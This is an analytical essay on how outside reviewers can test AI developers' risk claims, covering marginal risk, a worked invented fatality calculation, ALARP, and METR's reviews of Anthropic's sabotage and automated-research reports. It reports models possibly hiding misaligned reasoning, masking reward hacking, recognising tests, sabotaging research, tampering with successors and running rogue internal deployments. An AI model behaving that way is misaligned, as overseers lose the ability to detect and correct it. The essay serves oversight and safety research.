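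Companies struggle to establish the first claim even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. The claim about total risk can also be false when the other two are true. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of users, and an attacker may be able to do more with two models than with either alone. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

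A checker can find out how much the judgment depends on the comparison by asking for the risk against two baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI systems from one that already contains the most dangerous models available, and it reports that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. If a model adds a lot of risk against the first baseline but little against the second, the case for releasing it depends on what other companies have done.

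The benefits a developer claims need the same scrutiny. Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their downsides, and its February 2026 Risk Report includes a "risk-benefit determination" and a section on the benefits of the company's operating at the frontier, such as informing the world about AI. Benefits of this kind could support any release the company makes, so they can't show that a particular model is worth its risk. A checker should look for benefits that come from the release in question, with evidence of their size.

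Risks and benefits also have to be measured against the same baseline. If a company argues that its model adds little risk because attackers can already use a rival's model, the added benefit may be just as small, since defenders can use the rival's model too.

### Recorded disagreement

A unanimous decision is reassuring only if someone had the chance to object. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR.

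METR (2025) listed its areas of disagreement in its review. It thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Readers could thus see the main objection and how much it mattered to the reviewers, which they could not have learned from a statement that the reviewers agreed. Listing disagreements is more useful when reviewers find serious faults in the argument. METR (2026), for example, thought that the later report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

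### A hypothetical calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A fictional company has written into its framework that it will not release a model if one type of attack would cause more than 40 expected deaths a year. It estimates the risk by multiplying four factors:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that the model makes the difference × chance that the safeguards fail × deaths per successful attack

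"Makes the difference" means that the attack succeeds with the model's help and would have failed without it. The company's central estimates give 20 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. This is half the limit, so the company approves the release. The figure represents one successful attack about every 50 years, killing 1,000 people, with no deaths in most years.

But the company is unsure about every factor. The last column of the table shows the result if one factor is at the high end of its range and the other three stay at their central values.

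| Factor | Low | Central | High | Expected deaths a year if only this factor is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 8 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the model makes the difference | 0.8% | 2% | 5% | 50 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 1.25% | 5% | 20% | 80 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

Any one of the four changes would reverse the conclusion. The result ranges from 0.16 deaths a year when every factor is low to 2,500 when every factor is high.

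Those extremes are unlikely, because the company would have to be wrong in the same direction four times. Suppose that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the errors are independent, and that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low by the same multiple (a lognormal distribution). The 90% range for the total is then about 1.7 to 240 deaths, with roughly a one in three chance that the true figure is over 40.

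The median estimate is still 20, but the mean is about 63, because the errors on the high side are much larger in absolute terms. The model therefore passes if the company compares the median with its limit, and fails if it uses the mean. "Best estimate" commonly refers to either one, so unless the framework specifies which applies, the company can choose after seeing the results.

The earlier questions change the result too:

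- **A known error.** If attackers had a 10% chance of finding a route where the filters weren't running, the overall chance of safeguard failure would rise from 5% to 14.5%. Expected deaths would rise to 58.
- **Other threats.** Three separate threats of this size would total 60 expected deaths, although each would pass alone.
- **A rival's model.** If most of these attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the chance that this model makes the difference might fall to 0.5%. Expected deaths would fall to 5, and the world would be no safer than before.

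The unit a company uses to report risk also matters. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the same system can look low-risk per interaction and high-risk per year. In its example, the chance of a successful attack is 0.1% per attempt, about 2% per year and about 18% over ten years, and a company could honestly quote any of these figures.

Real estimates are even less certain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used a six-factor model of this kind to estimate the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. He considered a future AI system that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers with planning. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the system would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15%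 to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for deaths with the system ran from 1,200 to 305,000, so its low end was below the 2,000 he estimated without it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8,000, with a similarly wide range.

Righetti estimated the risk before safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes estimating residual risk as the difference between the risk if the developer releases the model and the safeguards work as well as they did in testing, and the risk if it doesn't release the model. If safeguards prevented 99% of the 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's central case, 120 expected deaths a year would remain.

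### The figures a critic would need

A critic can't redo a calculation like this without the developer's own numbers. The developer would need to publish:

- the limit, with its date, unit and time period, and whether it applies to the median, the average or a more cautious figure;
- a range for each factor, and whether it came from data, outside experts or the staff's own judgment;
- how often the safeguards fail against casual and skilled attackers, with an allowance for places where they aren't running;
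- the risk with and without safeguards, against both a world without modern AI and the models already available;
- the total across threats and models, with an explanation of any double counting;
- any benefits that influenced the decision, over the same period as the risk;
- the result that would have led the company to delay.

Publishing the failure rate for each route into the model could show criminals which one to try first, so a developer could reasonably publish an overall rate and show the rates for each route to an external reviewer.

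### What safety cases require

Feakins and colleagues explain that in industries that use safety cases, a developer should first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the likelihood or severity of any it can't eliminate, and document everything it did about the risk that remains. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

The company should at least be able to tell an external reviewer who the risk owner is, though Feakins and colleagues don't say that the public must know. "Leadership approved it" doesn't identify anyone who could explain why one more safeguard wasn't worth adding.

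In Britain, the usual reason for not reducing a risk further is that it is already "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Suppose the fictional company could halve its safeguard failures by spending $5 million a year on monitoring. This would prevent about 10 expected deaths a year, at $500,000 each, and the company would struggle to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. It would have a much better argument against spending $2 billion to prevent one more. Under ALARP, it should probably buy the monitoring even though it has already met its limit of 40, whereas a company that only checks whether it is under the limit would never consider doing so.

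ALARP works less well for the most extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the severity infinite, and they suggest ALARP for dealing with this. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk would be disproportionate, so the company could never stop reducing it. In practice, the company would have to put a finite value on the harm or set a separate limit on its probability, and a critic should ask which it did.

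Safety cases also can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases become less valuable when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and that relying on them could create a false sense of safety. This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof. The requirement to record which further measures the company rejected, and why, is still useful because it gives critics specific decisions to challenge.

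### How nuclear and drug regulators explain their decisions

Britain's nuclear regulator publishes its risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), nuclear regulators also require layers of protection, continuous auditing of the assumptions and an explicit analysis of uncertainty, rather than relying on a single estimate. The fictional company's central estimate of 20, given without its range, would not meet that standard.

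The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on written judgment. Its benefit-risk framework covers the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, reviewers set out the evidence and uncertainties separately from their conclusions and reasons. Section 505(l) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the agency to publish its review documents when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient. These include a summary that notes disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. An outside doctor can therefore accept the trial results and still point to the step in the reasoning they think is wrong.

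It is easier to judge whether a drug's risks are acceptable, because trials can measure how often most side effects occur, and the patients who bear the risk generally also get the benefit and can refuse the treatment. The victims of an AI-assisted attack might never have used the model. An AI company can still separate its evidence from its reasons and report when some of its reviewers disagreed.

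The bigger difference is that these regulators don't leave the final judgment to the company. In aviation, too, the US regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, at one per billion flight-hours. Developers of frontier models still choose their own limits, which gives them more reason to explain their choices.

### The dispute over numbers

The best argument for stating risk in numbers is that others can then show a company to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to disprove than one that damage will rise tenfold. Numbers also let people compare a risk with a limit and find which factor they disagree on. When Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers could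 not tell from the words whether the estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Critics argue that a precise-looking estimate can be little more than several guesses multiplied together. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and note that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, says in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that numerical risk limits measure risk directly but are difficult to implement reliably.

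Even the people building these risk models have had trouble finding enough experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its risk models, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, it used language models to simulate the expert panels. It also acknowledges that rare but enormous losses, which are the hardest to estimate, could account for much of the expected harm.

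Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends largely on how often the harm occurs. Ransomware attacks are common, so a forecast that losses will rise tenfold could be proved wrong within a year or two. The fictional company's attack is expected about once in 50 years. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be about a 14% chance of ten years without an attack, so a decade without one couldn't rule out a tenfold error at the usual 95% confidence level. For rare catastrophes, numbers are useful mainly for showing where people disagree, and experience may never show who was right.

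The objection about false precision applies much more to single estimates than to ranges, because readers can see that a range like "1.7 to 240" is imprecise. If the range extends well above and below the limit, the evidence doesn't settle whether the model meets the criterion, and the company has to explain why it went ahead anyway.

It's also too strong to say that only a quantified criterion can be contested, since outsiders can challenge the FDA's written reasons. But a qualitative reason has to include something that could turn out to be false. "The safeguards are sufficient" doesn't, and neither does an appeal to "holistic judgment". Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards. A company could write, for example:

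> If the model can break into a hardened network without help, we will release it only if five skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in four weeks and our monitoring catches at least 90% of secret test attacks within an hour. If either stops being true, we will suspend access.

This rule contains numbers but no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. An external reviewer could check whether the company followed it, and a critic could argue that a hostile government would spend much longer than four weeks. But the rule doesn't show that meeting these conditions makes the risk low enough. To show that, the company needs at least a rough account of how an attack would happen and how much harm it would do.

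*Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests writing catastrophe scenarios first and estimating their probability and cost as a separate step. A critic could then object that the company had left out an important scenario without having to dispute its estimates for the others.

A developer could use both methods, setting observable conditions for its safeguards and estimating a rough range for the harm. The results could conflict if the safeguards met every condition but the range still extended far above the limit. The developer should state in its framework, in advance, whether it would release the model in that case.

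## What outside reviewers found in unpublished evidence

Much of the evidence these checks require is unpublished, but companies have shown some of it to a few outside reviewers. The most detailed accounts come from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the four cases below, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but didn't always think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

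A reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion and still think the report doesn't support it. This matters because a company that reaches the right conclusion with a weak argument may later use the same argument to approve a model that really is dangerous.

| Anthropic's document | Its conclusion | Did METR agree? | Did METR think the document supported it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Risk is very low but not negligible | Yes | Yes, with three significant issues |
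| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, version of February 11, 2026 | Risk is very low but not negligible | Yes | In part; several supporting claims were weak |
| Automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report | Risk is very low | Yes | No |
| Automated research section of the August 2026 Risk Report | Risk is low, and AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress | Yes on the risk, but it thought the models might have crossed the threshold | The public version understated the speed-up |

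### The pilot report on sabotage

Bowman and colleagues defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, including doing deliberately poor safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, and distorting decisions inside governments. Their main premises in arguing against all nine were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

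METR spent about ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of alignment test data, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's autonomy thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about its tests of an early version of the model.

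METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities, and that training had not penalized the model for writing about scheming or deception in its reasoning. The second assumption matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

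Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake. A checklist alone would not have caught it, because the error came out only when METR asked for the evidence behind the answer.

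This finding weakened the second premise. METR's main worry was misaligned reasoning that the model never writes down, and training pressure made that more plausible. The finding also weakened the alignment tests, because a model's good behavior in a test is less reassuring if it can tell that it is being tested without reasoning about it in writing. METR rated both as significant issues. The third significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. At a company with weak precautions, either might be simple enough for a model that is unreliable at complex tasks.

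METR's smaller objections show what a careful reviewer looks for. Anthropic had counted the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as evidence that the model couldn't carry out complicated plans, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. Anthropic had also shown that its auditors could detect models that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviors. METR replied that those behaviors were so broad, common and easy to trigger that catching them was weak evidence that the auditors could catch subtler ones.

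Another objection concerned reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how training grades a model's work. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating it caught, which could teach a model either to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic argued that the model had learned to stop, because mentions of cheating in its reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. METR was unconvinced, since it isn't obvious how those two rates would compare in a model learning to hide its cheating.

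METR divided Anthropic's case into 16 claims. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with the other two, and found no issue serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. It endorsed that conclusion and thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to support it.

Anthropic's argument had improved by the time METR published its review. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the published version lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues must have been removed during the review. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of its points.

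Anthropic made small redactions and marked each one where it occurred. They covered how the company trains its models and filters training data, how its models differ, and the status of some internal research. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance, but asked Anthropic to summarize how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which measures how much computation would have been needed to get the same performance without better methods.

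METR could not verify that estimate directly, and it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time of publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The review therefore tested Anthropic's reasoning much better than it tested the facts Anthropic supplied, and a company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so.

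### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but thought that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. The review exists in two versions because Anthropic shared an unredacted draft dated February 11 and a revised one on March 3.

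METR's main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. It knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the tests had missed and suspected there might be more of the same kind. It also thought the model's ability to recognize tests could be making the results less reliable.

How much a clean test result should lower our estimate of risk depends on the tests' sensitivity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests would catch such a flaw 90% of the time, but only to about 5% if they would catch it half the time.

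METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model. Someone checking that decision should give more weight to METR's doubts than to its final conclusion. A few weeks without major incidents are also weaker evidence about sabotage than about most harms, because Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes actions whose consequences come much later.

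### Automated research

In its February 2026 argument about automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff, which it interpreted as showing that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher.

In its May review, METR objected to the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 people had all said no, up to 18% of similar staff could have said yes, at 95% confidence. A bigger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if the staff were collectively wrong about what the model could do.

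METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers, and METR thought this could also add to the risk. So even if Anthropic was right that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, its argument may have missed part of the risk.

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on its evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR therefore did not confirm Anthropic's argument, but it did not consider the model dangerous either.

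It's harder to say what stayed secret in this case, because a report can omit most of its evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey itself. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit it.

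As with the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR reviewed both the original text and a revised one and described the differences in an appendix. It recommended that readers use the original review, which covers the report as METR received it. The updated review covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

The updated review is the one to use for deciding whether to believe the current report. The original review is better evidence of what Anthropic considered good enough before an outsider objected, and is more useful for judging decisions the company made based on the first draft. If reviewers published only their verdict on the final text, companies could submit weak drafts and let the reviewers fix them, and the public would never know how much had needed fixing.

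### Internal agents at four companies

Those reviews all started from an argument that Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, independently assessed the misalignment risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It focused on "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission or control. A reviewer who assesses the risk directly can look for problems that a company left out of its own argument.

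METR also said that, except where its report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. Disclosing this lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust without seeing the redacted information.

The assessment covered only the month ending March 16, 2026, and internal models change quickly. Agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Even a perfect assessment of the agents in use in March would have revealed little about the models OpenAI was testing by then.

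### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes a more elaborate misalignment argument than the pilot did, with eight main claims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. If they do, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, which relies partly on the kind of alignment tests that METR had already questioned twice. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

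METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was much less thorough than the pilot review. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they could not discover something like the unreported training pressure on Opus 4. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

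The August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review might catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent, because the question is whether Claude models are misaligned.

Outside reviewers examined the section on automated research more closely. In July 2026, Anthropic had adopted a new threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarizes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is responsible, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

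In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

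The public wording was arguably accurate, but it left out that Anthropic was too close to the threshold to tell which side it was on. A safety margin of 2% would have put the 1.97 figure over the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, so crossing it doesn't by itself make the risk high, but an early warning isn't much use to readers who learn about it months later.

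### METR's assessment of the acceleration

METR published that review on November 5 alongside its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For the eleven weeks up to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside the company (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. They interviewed about 15 employees, whereas the pilot review interviewed one for its check on the checklist, and they examined performance data on both released and unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

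METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

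The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. An outsider can't choose between these without knowing more about how each company trains its models.

Scores for unreleased models made a big difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The internal models made that explanation untenable, in his view. (RSI in his title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

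METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Readers can't see why METR reached its conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

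Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a description of how to double the pace of AI research would be valuable to competitors and publishing it could make the problem worse. But the redactions affected the threshold's two conditions unevenly. Readers have data they can use to argue about whether the pace of progress doubled, but much less information about the cause because, as Cotra observes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration from continuing.

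More disclosure wouldn't have settled everything. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain. Anthropic's threshold also uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with a period that ran to October 2025. If AI was already helping considerably by then, METR's baseline was too fast and the true speed-up was larger. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace at some earlier time, the speed-up by Anthropic's definition was smaller.

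Outsiders can do a rough consistency check. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, along with more computing power. If AI doubles overall progress through better methods alone, researchers have to be finding those methods about two to three times as fast. She then assumes that research output depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments:

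research output ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, producing two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. Because the easy discoveries are made first, she puts the figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from using internal models.

The agreement is weak evidence because the equal weighting is an assumption, Cotra considers the result very uncertain, and the staff's estimates are the kind of self-report that METR had found unreliable in May.

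### Anthropic's statement about its threshold

METR published its assessment on November 5. Earlier that week, Anthropic had disclosed in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, as Cotra reported. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold.

The dates don't show that METR's assessment caused the change. METR worked inside Anthropic until October 29, and Anthropic had to read the assessment to redact it. Anthropic's staff therefore knew what METR had found before the public did, and they also had their own data.

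Anthropic's reason also differed from METR's. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, while METR had mainly measured past progress. Under the policy, either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. Reporting that Anthropic had confirmed METR's finding would therefore be misleading, even though both pointed to the same threshold.

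Anthropic made the statement in a document for investors, so people who read only its safety publications might have missed it. The wording of such filings can change between versions, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17. Anyone quoting the statement should therefore record which amendment it came from.

### The evidence that changed reviewers' minds

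Information about how a company trained its model affected an argument most directly. METR could not have learned from any score that training might have taught Opus 4 to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Providing this information also takes a company less work than a new round of testing, although in this case Anthropic had to investigate before it had the information itself.

Data on unreleased models seem to have changed the most minds. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the result surprised many others who follow the field. Because the company has not released its newest models, the public record lags behind progress, and the lag matters more as progress gets faster.

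METR changed its view of only one sentence after reading the private version of the August report, but that sentence told the public whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. A reviewer could make this kind of comparison in an afternoon by asking for the internal wording of each main conclusion and checking whether the public version sounds more certain.

Staff opinion and figures without the underlying data were less persuasive. The survey of 16 employees did little to persuade METR. Anthropic's effective-compute estimate helped persuade METR that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, but METR had to trust that the number was right.

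## Setting up an external review

METR had to take some of Anthropic's facts on trust, and a more skilled reviewer would have had to do the same. The terms the developer and reviewer agree on beforehand heavily affect what a review can establish.

### The question for the reviewer

A developer can ask outsiders to test its model, to check whether it followed its own framework, or to assess its whole argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A test can confirm that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, as AISI did for Astra's hacking ability. A compliance audit can reveal that the company skipped a step it had promised to take, but a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Only a review of the whole argument can find that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. When a company describes a release as independently reviewed, a reader should first find out which kind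 of review it was.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organizations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
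- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much easier to check than "the safeguards are sufficient". One confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the third, although Apollo could not prove it by searching for months and finding nothing. But none of the four is about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI has also limited the first round of assessments to alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. As OpenAI describes them, these assessments would not check the main argument for releasing Astra, which was that its safeguards stop criminals from using its hacking ability.

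Reviewers disagree about whether to start from a developer's claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) replies, in effect, that companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather outsiders formed their own hypotheses about the risk, looked for evidence and published as much of it as they can.

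Cotra is probably right about most of what companies have published so far, but Apollo's list suggests that a reviewer can negotiate more precise claims. Another weakness of checking claims is that the developer can leave out any it would struggle to defend, so the terms should let the reviewer add questions. For its first assessment at OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run that OpenAI selected.

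A review can also be right about what it examined but mislead people about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might examine the well-protected flagship product and miss a riskier internal model, or test a model before the company gives it a new tool. A company may also protect its public product well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Anthropic's feedback platforms, for example, lacked classifiers that were running elsewhere, so an auditor who examined only its other systems could have missed the gap. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

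### Timing

Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions before deployment. A review at this stage can still change the release decision, but the reviewer has little time. Twenty-seven days before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in the model. METR spent about ten weeks on its pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report. A review of that length, started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, would have delayed Astra by about six weeks.

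Testing only the finished model is also too late to catch some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could tamper with its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a reviewer can't assess by questioning the model.

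A reviewer who works after release, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6, has more evidence but less influence. The review is still useful for the next release, particularly if the company intends to reuse the argument.

Splitting the review into stages seems better than choosing one date for it. A reviewer could examine the acceptance criterion and the company's procedures months ahead, test the model and its safeguards just before release, and return after an incident or a major change. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix. They also want every audit to state the assumptions it depends on, so that its conclusion lapses automatically when one of them stops being true.

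### Access to models, records and staff

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer could buy, according to Brundage and colleagues. That access is enough to find some jailbreaks, but not to compare the model with and without safeguards, read its unedited reasoning, or find out how the company trained it.

Documents and logs are useful only if the reviewer can tell what is missing from them. If a company chooses which 10,000 transcripts to hand over, those transcripts establish little about the rest. A reviewer who draws 3,000 at random from a complete log and finds no serious problems can be 95% confident that such problems appear in less than about 0.1% of the log, provided that the reviewer would recognize one. The agreement should specify who draws the sample and from which records.

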